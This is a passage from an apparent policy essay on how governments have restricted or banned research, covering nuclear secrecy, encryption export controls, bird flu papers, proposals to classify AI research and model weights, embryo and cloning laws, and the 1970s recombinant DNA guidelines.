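The program seems to have succeeded in hiding technology. New words in the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in print until the war ended. This doesn't show that Germany or Japan lacked the technology, so we can't use it to judge whether the military benefit justified the loss. The program also had unusual advantages, because inventors had to bring their work to the government to get a patent and many had a patriotic reason to cooperate.

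### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public documents and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons. The Energy Department saw a draft and decided it contained Restricted Data.

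The magazine refused to remove the material, so the government went to court. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication while the case continued. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, but one in its favor could contribute to a nuclear war.

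The restriction lasted about six months. Warren's order bound the magazine, Morland and anyone working with them, but other people could consult the same public sources and could infer from the lawsuit that Morland was probably on the right track. On 16 September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur weapons researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

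Even with a secrecy law and a court order, the government could not control information that determined outsiders could work out for themselves. Because the case ended before an appeals court ruled, it is still unclear whether the government can constitutionally apply the born-secret rule to private citizens. Warren's order remains the main example of an American court blocking the publication of privately gathered scientific information.

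### Cryptography

Until the 1970s governments did most serious research on codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method that lets strangers communicate privately without first exchanging a secret key. The spread of strong codes could make it harder for the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept foreign communications. In 1978 the government placed secrecy orders on two civilian inventions, a cipher device by the computer scientist George Davida and a telephone scrambler called the Phasorphone. The inventors complained to the press, and the government lifted both orders within months.

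The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers cooperated, but the arrangement could not stop others from publishing. In 1989, for example, Xerox withheld a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, obtained a copy and posted it online.

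Export controls gave the government a stronger power, because American law treated encryption software as a weapon. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. He had described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the government was making him ask permission to speak.

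The rules were hard to defend partly because they treated paper and computer disks differently. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing encryption code but refused to let him export a disk containing the same code. Anyone abroad could type or scan the printed pages into a computer, so the refusal mostly just made the code less convenient for them to use.

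A federal trial court ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so it deserves protection as speech. The licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and gave applicants no effective way to challenge a decision in court. The appeals court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they could, the Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2000 to let people post publicly available encryption code online after notifying the government.

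The government probably gave way for commercial reasons as well as because of litigation. American software companies were losing foreign customers who wanted strong encryption and could get it from programmers abroad. The restriction therefore cost a large domestic industry money while becoming less and less effective. *The Progressive* had a principled case, but no comparable industry supported the magazine.

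### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

In 1985, President Reagan issued a directive meant to settle how far the government could restrict open science. It followed a dispute over whether Soviet scientists were collecting useful technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded in 1982 that universities were only a small source of such leaks and that broad controls would do more harm than good.

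The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It excludes product development and other work that companies usually keep to themselves. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must classify it. If the research isn't classified, the directive forbids any restrictions on conducting or reporting it except those set by statute.

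This is meant to make officials choose between classifying research and leaving it unrestricted. Classification is expensive because everyone involved needs a clearance and a secure place to work, so an agency has to consider a result important enough to justify it. An informal label such as "sensitive" would cost the agency almost nothing, and officials could apply it to much more research. The existing order on classification also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

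The directive is presidential policy, so a later president can withdraw it. It doesn't override the Atomic Energy Act, the Invention Secrecy Act or the export laws. It also protects only federally funded work, although export rules contain a similar exemption for research that scientists intend to publish, whoever pays for it.

### The bird flu papers

Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch the same flu viruses as people. In 2011, when American officials considered restricting publication, the experiments were already finished and Fouchier had described his results at a conference.

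In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts who advise the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to omit "experimental details and mutation data" from papers on a virus. *Science as Speech* (Ram, 2017) describes this as a request for censorship. The board had no power to enforce it. The journals delayed publication but wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them to track the virus.

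No system existed for choosing which flu researchers around the world should receive the details and stopping them from passing the details on. Classification would have excluded many of the foreign scientists who most needed the results, and the United States could not classify a paper in a Dutch laboratory. In March 2012 the board reversed itself after reviewing revised papers and new evidence. It now thought knowledge of the mutations could improve international surveillance. The members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six, and both appeared in full that spring and summer.

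The Dutch government, by contrast, had legal power over publication. European export rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses, and officials decided that sending Fouchier's paper to an American journal was an export. Fouchier thought the exemption for basic research applied but requested a licence under protest. The government granted it in April 2012. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that he had needed one, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds.

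The Netherlands required a scientist to ask permission to publish, then granted it. Its rule had more legal force than the American board's request, but the public still learned the same details. By the time both governments intervened, several laboratories, two journals and a conference audience knew about the results, and no good options remained. The governments could have set conditions earlier, when they approved or funded the experiments.

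### The free-speech argument against restricting research

Bernstein and *The Progressive* wanted to publish work they had already done. Some legal scholars argue that free speech also protects the research itself. Their argument, which relies on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, has roughly these steps:

1. The First Amendment protects the publication of scientific results.
2. Scientists can't publish a result that the law prevents them from discovering.
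3. A law that blocks research to keep people from learning something therefore restricts speech.
4. The government may restrict speech because of its content only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.
5. Many restrictions on research fail that test, because the harm is speculative or a milder rule would prevent it.

The first premise is fairly secure. The second is true but proves little by itself, since many laws stop people from gathering information. Trespassing laws prevent some journalism, for example, but few people would call them censorship. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld limits on travel to Cuba, reasoning that the right to publish doesn't include an unlimited right to gather information.

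Ram focuses on the third premise. Scholars had tried to defend experiments as symbolic acts, like burning a flag, or as necessary steps toward later speech. Ram considers both analogies unhelpful and asks instead why the government is regulating. If the government wants to suppress the production of knowledge, courts should examine the law under the First Amendment even if it never mentions publication. On this view, a rule that protects women from coercion when they provide eggs for cloning research is easier to justify than a ban meant to keep scientists from learning how to clone.

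Under Ram's test, incidental restrictions such as safety codes raise no free-speech problem, but substantive ones might. The test is hard to apply because governments often have several purposes. A ban on enhancing a virus could aim to prevent a laboratory accident, which is a physical danger, or to keep terrorists from learning the method. The wording could be identical in either case, so a court would have to infer the purpose from the legislature's debates and from what the law leaves unregulated. A well-advised legislature would emphasize the risk of an accident, because that purpose is less likely to raise a free-speech problem.

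The last premise is also weaker than it looks, because courts sometimes accept predicted harms. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government didn't have to show that any particular training would lead to an attack. Many judges would probably defer to the government at least as much about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

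The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects experiments. Federal appeals courts have struck down several state bans on fetal research, but they did so because the laws were too vague for doctors to know what they prohibited. A First Amendment challenge would be more likely to succeed against a ban than against a funding limit, such as the federal grant policies on embryos and pathogens, because the government has wide freedom to choose what it pays for.

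Even with a constitutional right to publish, scientists would also have to decide whether they should. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, separates the view that the state should leave scientists free from the view that scientists may ignore how others will use their results, and argues against the second by comparing knowledge with other tools. Someone who sells chemicals with a legitimate use should still consider whether the buyer is likely to make illegal drugs. On that reasoning, Fouchier and Kawaoka had to consider misuse even if no government could stop them from publishing.

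### Proposals to classify AI research

The same questions arise for a law that would make some AI research secret. Mark and Scher consider a scheme, modeled partly on the Atomic Energy Act, in which agencies could classify methods that help people build dangerous AI. They think Congress could write a version that would survive in court, but they don't say it should take priority over other policies.

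Congress would almost certainly have to act before the government could bar companies from publishing AI research they fund themselves. Ordinary classification doesn't cover such research, so the president could not simply declare it secret. The Invention Secrecy Act could apply to an AI invention if the developer sought a patent, and computers were a category on both the 1971 and 2009 lists. Agencies can also require secrecy in contracts. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a similar agreement, a former CIA officer's promise to submit writings for review. A company that wants defense work might accept the same condition for part of its research.

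Enforcing the scheme against everyone else would usually mean stopping publication in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The usual standard comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. The standard requires the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

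Most AI research would be hard to fit under that standard. Suppose a university team finds a way to train models with half the computation. Publishing it might bring dangerous models closer, but only after others had spent time and money building them, and the method would also make harmless models cheaper. The government would have a better case against a paper with exact instructions for making a widely available model help design a biological weapon. A law that classified only narrowly defined results of that kind would have some chance in court, but one that covered "advanced AI research" would probably fail.

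Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They think it probably doesn't protect model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that a model learns in training, because people don't use those numbers to communicate ideas.

In the Bernstein appeal, which they cite as support, the court left open whether object code, the machine-readable version of a program, is protected. They misread the decision as a refusal to protect it. Their conclusion about weights is still plausible, though researchers who publish weights could reply that others need the weights to check a scientific claim.

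Mark and Scher think licensing is easier to defend than classification. A developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Officials would have to follow clear standards, decide promptly, justify any refusal and allow an appeal to a court. The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged lacked most of those protections.

Courts could still apply a demanding test to a licence if officials judged a model by what it writes, for instance by checking whether it explains how to make a biological weapon. Mark and Scher expect courts to find the danger of such weapons more persuasive than predictions that people will lose control of AI. They also warn that an agency following normal procedures may be too slow for a field that changes this quickly.

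### The brief control on exporting model weights

The United States came closest to restricting the spread of AI models through export law. In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced chips and model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies.

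The rule did not apply to weights that a developer had published. It was therefore meant to keep foreign rivals from obtaining a company's private model, but the company could still release the model to everyone. That exemption followed the long-standing treatment of published information in export law and avoided much of the constitutional trouble that had arisen over encryption. But it also meant that the rule didn't cover public releases, which a developer can't reverse once people have downloaded the weights.

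On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Chip makers and several foreign governments had objected, mainly to the limits on selling chips. The administration dropped the control on weights along with the rest of the rule, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of whether a separate control on weights could have survived.

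### Companies that already keep their work secret

The largest AI companies hold back much of their research without any law requiring it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Companies can also use trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements with staff to keep research secret.

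Commercial secrecy differs from a secrecy rule because the company decides when to end it. It can publish a method to attract researchers, release weights to weaken a competitor or sell access to a model it once considered too risky. Its employees can also take what they know to another firm. A secrecy rule could prevent some of this, but it could not stop the company from using its own discoveries to build stronger models. It also could not bind foreign developers such as China's DeepSeek, which publishes model weights that anyone can download.

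The leading American companies would give up relatively little if Congress classified the methods they already hide, and they might welcome a rule that kept rivals from publishing equivalent methods. University researchers and developers of open models would lose much more, because the researchers depend on publication for their careers and the developers depend on it for their users. These two groups would be the most likely to challenge a secrecy rule and, because they would have the strongest free-speech case, the most likely to win.

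## National bans on moral grounds: embryo research, cloning and heritable gene editing

Legislators who banned research on human embryos, instead of restricting its funding or publication, mostly thought it was morally wrong rather than dangerous. Other countries with similar laboratories and the same medical needs licensed the research.

### One experiment under four legal systems

Suppose a couple donates a frozen embryo left over from fertility treatment to a scientist, who wants to grow it in a dish for ten days to learn why so many pregnancies fail early. The experiment would be a crime in Germany, but it would need a licence in the United Kingdom and ethical review under government guidelines in China and Japan.

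| Country | Main rule | Longest prison term | Who decides | How often the law has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No research that uses up embryos; some imported stem cells allowed | 3 years for embryo research, 5 for cloning or heritable editing | Courts; a federal institute for stem cells | Embryo law of 1990, amended in 2011; stem cell law of 2002, amended in 2008 |
| United Kingdom | Research up to 14 days, with a licence | 2 years without a licence, 10 for passing the limit | A specialist regulator | Law of 1990, with one general revision in 2008 |
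| China | Research up to 14 days under guidelines; no implanting of edited or cloned embryos | 7 years for implanting | Ethics committees and ministries; courts | Guidelines of 2003; criminal code amended in 2020 |
| Japan | Research up to 14 days under guidelines; no implanting of cloned embryos | 10 years for implanting | Ethics committees and ministries | Cloning law of 2000; guidelines revised several times, most recently in 2026 |

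Britain and Japan allow more research than Germany, but their laws carry longer prison terms, so sentence length is a poor guide to how much a law restricts research.

Germany's *Embryo Protection Act* (1990) punishes anyone who uses an embryo "for a purpose not serving its preservation", or who fertilizes an egg for any purpose other than making the woman it came from pregnant. No official can grant an exception. The act lets scientists edit eggs and sperm in a dish if nobody can use them for fertilization.

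The act did not cover stem cells already taken from embryos abroad. When the neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle asked for a grant to work on such cells, parliament had to decide whether to allow imports. *German Stem Cell Act* recounts that members considered three proposals on 30 January 2002: to ban imports outright, to allow them for important research, or, as a compromise, to ban them with narrow exceptions. The outright ban led on the first ballot but fell short of a majority, and the compromise then beat it by about 340 votes to 265.

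The Bundestag's *Stem Cell Act* (2002) let scientists import only stem cells derived before 1 January 2002, from embryos left over from fertility treatment whose donors had not been paid. Scientists must also show that their research is important and that it could not be done with animal cells or other human cells. The Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, decides each application after hearing from a commission of five scientists and four specialists in ethics and theology. It may not refuse an application just because the cells came from an embryo.

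The cut-off date was meant to keep German demand from causing the destruction of embryos abroad. President Bush's 2001 funding rule used a similar date, but the German date also applies to privately funded research. In April 2008 the German parliament moved its date to 1 May 2007 (DRZE, *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany*). The change helped scientists who needed newer cells but weakened the rationale for the date, because foreign laboratories could now hope for another change.

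When He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting research embryos, but no criminal law specifically covered what he had done. A court in Shenzhen convicted him in December 2019 of practicing medicine without a licence, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). A year later, China amended its criminal code to make implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven in especially serious cases.

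The amendment does not restrict laboratory research. *What counts as an embryo?* (Sawai, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) compares six Asian legal systems and finds that China still regulates embryo research mostly through guidelines, which officials treat as binding but can revise quickly. Japan has a similar division. Its statute makes implanting a cloned embryo a crime, while guidelines cover most laboratory work.

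### Why the British law lasted

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider fertility treatment and embryo research. In 1984 it recommended allowing scientists to study embryos for up to 14 days under a licensing authority. Three of the sixteen members rejected such research altogether. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the committee set aside the question of when an embryo becomes a person and looked for rules that people with opposing beliefs could accept.

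The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future head-to-tail axis, appears around day 14. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argue that it isn't yet a single individual. A 14-day limit is also easy to apply. As Warnock put it, "everyone can count to 14" (quoted in *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*). The statute treats the streak as having appeared by day 14 at the latest (*Activities governed by the Act*), so an inspector can check the laboratory's calendar without examining the embryo.

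A clear limit also needed a law and an agency to apply it. An American government ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979, but Congress never enacted it and no agency had the job of applying it. Britain created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses each project and inspects laboratories, so Parliament didn't have to vote whenever scientists had a new idea.

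The regulator also helped Parliament change the law when necessary. *Law, ethics, and the human right to science* (Murphy, 2025) credits the regulator's commitment to public participation with making it easier than expected to legalize mitochondrial donation, which American law keeps out of clinics. According to an article on PoliticsHome, the act has been updated only once in 35 years. That count includes only the general revision of 2008, and narrower regulations also permitted stem cell research in 2001 and mitochondrial donation in 2015.

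The Warnock committee's report was not enough to win over a hostile Parliament. In February 1985, Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research won its main vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, and it failed only because opponents used up the time available for it. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) describes how scientists reversed this opposition.

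Preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD) lets doctors test embryos for an inherited disease before choosing one to implant. Powell abhorred embryo research but approved of PGD, which divided opponents of the research. Campaigners for the scientists therefore stressed that developing PGD required embryo research, and Powell demanded to see projects that were working on it. Few scientists had been working on PGD, but interest grew quickly from 1986. In April 1990, five days before the decisive Commons vote, a London team announced the first pregnancies after PGD. MPs then supported embryo research by 364 votes to 193.

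The limit also didn't stop any research for a quarter of a century, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for 14 days. The German ban, by contrast, stopped work that scientists could already do. The British law has lasted, which shows that a commission, a clear limit and a regulator can sustain a compromise, but the limit was under little pressure until about 2016.

### Proposals to extend the 14-day limit

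Scientists can now grow embryos up to the limit and must then destroy them. They particularly want to study the third and fourth weeks, when organs start to form and many congenital disorders begin. Tissue donated after a miscarriage or termination is available only from about day 28.

The international stem cell society dropped its blanket opposition to longer embryo experiments in 2021. The Dutch government's health advisers later recommended a 28-day limit, according to *Human embryo research*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows. The UK regulator, the HFEA, also asked for an extension to 28 days in November 2024, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

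The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an influential British ethics body, made the newest proposal on 8 December 2026, recommending a legal maximum of 30 days. The HFEA had requested the council's 18-month review, according to *The ethics of extending limit on embryo research* (Marsden, 2026). Researchers who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a limit for each project, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition. A study that needed only 21 days would have to stop at 21. The two days beyond the HFEA's figure of 28 would give researchers a better chance of seeing the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finish closing.

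The council's working group considered options ranging from a complete ban to leaving all limits to the regulator, and discussed them with 110 members of the public. A limit of 56 days drew less support, according to *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. The Chinese article quotes the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge as saying that an embryo at 30 days is still far from being able to feel pain.

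Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Arizona State University, objects in the same article that useful discoveries don't justify removing an ethical boundary. He points out that nobody may destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain, even if the person consents and the experiment would certainly teach us something. The comparison will persuade only people who already think an embryo deserves much of the protection a person does. A more troubling objection is that a limit does little to restrict research if legislators move it as soon as scientists reach it.

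Defenders of an extension can reply that 14 days was always a compromise. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* discusses the gradualist view that an embryo acquires moral status as it develops. Gradualists can accept a later limit, but their view gives no reason to choose day 30 over day 28 or day 40. The council bases its case for day 30 on what scientists could learn by studying embryos up to that point and what the public would accept. Only Parliament can change the limit, and whether it will is unclear.

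Counting days also doesn't work for embryo models, which scientists assemble from stem cells to imitate early development. A model has no day of fertilization to count from and may skip stages. In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics warned against simply treating models as embryos, saying that a similar legal interpretation had effectively halted the research in Australia. Japan brought models under its guidelines in April 2026 without setting a fixed time limit. Scientists there must justify their culture period as the shortest that would answer their question, and they may not transfer a model to a womb.

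### How broad cloning bans lost

After Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, hardly any politician defended making a cloned baby. Passing a ban was still difficult because the same technique can produce embryos for research, and legislators disagreed about whether to allow that.

The US House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 on 31 July 2001 to ban both uses. *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a survey by The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes human cloning, reports that 63 Democrats voted for the bill and 19 Republicans voted against it. The House passed the ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155. The Senate never voted on either bill, because neither a broad ban nor a narrow one could get the 60 votes needed to end debate.

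The narrow alternative would have made it a crime to implant a cloned embryo but still allowed cloning for research. Opponents called this "clone and kill" because scientists could make a cloned embryo but would then have to freeze or destroy it. People who believe that an embryo has a right to life could consider such a law worse than having no law.

A narrow ban, covering only cloning to produce children, might have passed if those opponents had accepted it as a first step. The House rejected a narrow substitute by 178 votes to 249 in 2001, and another narrow bill by 204 to 213 in 2007, under a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority. Each side preferred no law to the other side's law, and the United States still has no federal statute against cloning a baby. Among the states, The New Atlantis counted seven that banned all human cloning and ten that banned only cloning to produce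 children.

In November 2001 a British court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the 1990 act, and by 4 December Parliament had made implanting one a crime. It could pass this narrow ban quickly because it had already voted to allow research cloning under licence, and the new bill did not reopen that question.

The same dispute prevented a treaty at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a convention against reproductive cloning in 2001, and every government that spoke opposed the practice. But the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the ban also cover research cloning. In November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter. Governments then settled for a declaration instead of a treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

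The declaration calls on countries to prohibit all human cloning that is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". It is not binding, and Britain, India and South Korea, which wanted to permit research cloning, voted against it. A narrow ban that did not cover research cloning would have had a better chance as a treaty than in the US House, because its supporters included many governments that opposed the declaration. But the treaty would still have needed signatures from countries that regarded research cloning as killing.

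### Heritable editing after He Jiankui

Bans on heritable editing have met much less resistance. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of those 75 allowed exceptions. None of the 96 expressly permitted it.

South Africa seemed about to become the first. In May 2024 its National Health Research Ethics Council issued guidelines for research on heritable editing that envisaged clinical trials eventually. Critics said that South African law forbade such trials. The dispute is partly about grammar. Section 57(1) of the National Health Act has two parts, followed by a phrase about purpose:

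- (a) nobody may "manipulate any genetic material", including that of embryos;
- (b) nobody may do anything else, such as transferring a nucleus or splitting an embryo;
- "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being".

If the last phrase applies only to part (b), part (a) bans editing. If it applies to both, the section bans only cloning. Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025) defend the second reading in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*. They note that the phrase stands on its own line, aligned with the main sentence, and argue that on the first reading part (a) would outlaw even ordinary fertility treatment, which also involves handling genetic material. The layout argument is persuasive, but the fertility treatment argument is less so, because a court could take "manipulate" to mean "alter", which would ban editing but not ordinary treatment.

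A second provision lets the health minister permit research on embryos up to 14 days old. Thaldar and colleagues argue that this limit would not rule out a trial in which an edited embryo grows for nine months, because it is meant to restrict experiments that destroy embryos in the laboratory. Once a doctor has transferred the embryo, they argue, the research is on the pregnant woman, and the rules on human subjects apply instead. They add that the constitution protects freedom of scientific research. No court has ruled on any of this.

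The council repealed the guidelines in July 2025 and replaced them with an indefinite placeholder. Thaldar and colleagues, who supported the guidelines, blame both misleading criticism and the council's procedure. The council had consulted research ethics committees but not geneticists or the wider public, so few people felt committed to the result. In a 2022 exercise, South Africans who had time to study the issue strongly supported editing to prevent serious inherited disease or give immunity to HIV and tuberculosis, provided it was safe. They opposed using it to enhance intelligence or appearance.

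Scientists themselves have called for temporary bans on heritable gene editing. In 2019 eighteen researchers and ethicists from seven countries, including two inventors of the CRISPR gene-editing method, proposed in *Nature* that governments ban its clinical use for a fixed period of perhaps five years. In May 2025 three bodies representing the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members develop treatments that change a patient's own cells and can't be inherited. A moratorium would barely affect this work, which could suffer considerably if heritable editing harmed a child and turned the public against gene editing in general.

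The burden would fall on would-be parents and a few new companies. These include Origin Genomics in New York and Preventive, a San Francisco company that announced about $30 million in funding in October 2025. Preventive says it will study whether embryo editing can be made safe before anyone tries it in a pregnancy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in countries that allow the technique, including the United Arab Emirates.

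### Whether bans only move research abroad

Opponents of national bans often argue that the work will move abroad, and the law usually permits this. Skene (2007), in *Undertaking Research in Other Countries*, found that no country had directly extended its embryo research law to its citizens' work abroad. Governments reserve laws that apply abroad for conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as making chemical weapons or sexually abusing children. An Australian scientist could therefore legally make cloned embryos in Britain while the same work was a crime at home. Germany was stricter in practice, because its scientists feared that even advising a foreign partner might be a crime. A 2008 amendment limited the penalty to work inside Germany.

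Some scientists did move. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell researcher, left San Francisco for Cambridge in 2001, and Miodrag Stojkovic went from Munich to Newcastle, where he helped clone a human embryo. Brüstle stayed in Germany and imported cells from Israel. There is no good count of how many others moved, or stayed and changed topics. The publication counts suggest that strict laws reduced stem cell research at home, but they can't show how much of it was done abroad instead.

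Mitochondrial replacement fits the opponents' argument well. The New York clinic finished the procedure in Mexico, and doctors in Ukraine and Greece have also used it. Britain has licensed it, and in 2025 a team in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born through it.

Many countries never banned reproductive cloning, yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Heritable editing is almost as rare. The only three children known to have been born from edited embryos came from He Jiankui's experiment. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead.

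Bans don't fully explain why cloning and heritable gene editing are rare, because cloning stayed rare even where it was legal. Both techniques are unsafe, and most scientists would shun a colleague who tried them. Demand is also small. Few couples who carry a genetic disease need editing, because they can usually have a healthy child by testing their embryos and choosing an unaffected one. Mitochondrial replacement spread because testing can't help some women, whose eggs all carry the faulty DNA.

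## Bans to prevent physical harm: genetic engineering, geoengineering and weapons

Bans meant to prevent physical harm, unlike moral prohibitions, depend on a prediction of harm that experiments can show to be wrong. That is roughly what happened with genetic engineering. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes. NIH imposed strict rules on the field in 1976 and had relaxed most of them by 1982.

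### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that an escaped strain could spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much simpler method, which made such experiments feasible for many laboratories.

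In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, acting as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins if they did not naturally have these traits. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

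The committee had no power to punish anyone who ignored it, but Berg later wrote that laboratories "universally observed" the pause, in an article quoted in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study. Berg was hardly a neutral judge, but his claim is plausible because the pause covered only a few experiments for about seven months, in a field small enough that many of the researchers knew one another.

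The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 140 people came, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials. They agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still advised against the most dangerous experiments. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda, although five Soviet scientists attended.

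### The federal guidelines of 1976

NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines, released on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with standard precautions, to P4, which required airlocks and a shower on the way out. They also prohibited a short list of experiments, including any deliberate release of an altered organism.

The penalty for breaking the guidelines was losing NIH money, so they were a funding limit and did not bind companies. In 1978, Britain used its workplace safety law to make every laboratory, public or private, notify the authorities before starting genetic engineering work.

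Compliance in the United States depended mostly on committees at each university and on scientists' honesty. In 1977 a team in San Francisco studying rat insulin used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified as safe. The scientists destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version, but the public learned of the lapse only when a journalist at *Science* reported it.

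The rules also hampered useful research. Walter Gilbert of Harvard wanted to make bacteria produce human insulin, which required P4 containment because it involved a natural human gene. In 1978 his team had to travel to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, where the experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech, a young California company, avoided the P4 requirement by using an insulin gene that chemists had synthesized, which the guidelines treated as less risky. That September it announced that it had produced human insulin in bacteria.

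### The moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory for this research, and an exposé in a local weekly alerted Cambridge's residents and its mayor, Alfred Vellucci. The city council held its first hearing on the day NIH released the guidelines. After a second hearing on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to *Current Opinion*, an article published at the time in the radical scientists' magazine Science for the People. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, so simpler recombinant DNA work could continue. The council later extended it for another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

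The council also set up a citizens' board. In a letter of 6 August, the City of Cambridge asked it to decide whether P3 research might harm public health. According to Cambridge Day, seven residents served on the board, including a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and they met twice a week for four months. None had done biological research. They heard both sides and in December unanimously recommended allowing the work with safeguards.

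In February 1977 Mayor Vellucci proposed banning the research. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that his amendment failed and the council adopted the board's rules instead. The final vote was unanimous. Even Vellucci supported the ordinance, which The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* called an admission of defeat. The ordinance (Cambridge City Council, 1977) built on the NIH guidelines, which had been a condition of federal grants, and made them law in the city for laboratories with or without federal money. It also added local duties, such as writing a manual of laboratory procedures.

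The moratorium ended on schedule partly because the council had given the board a specific question and a deadline, and both the universities and their critics had reason to accept the board's answer. The arrangement also adapted well. When the Swiss-based company Biogen announced plans in 1980 for a plant in Cambridge, the council brought the board back to study commercial production, The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported. Vellucci warned that this "could become a giant industry". Biogen moved to Cambridge, which is now one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

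### Why Congress did not act and NIH relaxed its rules

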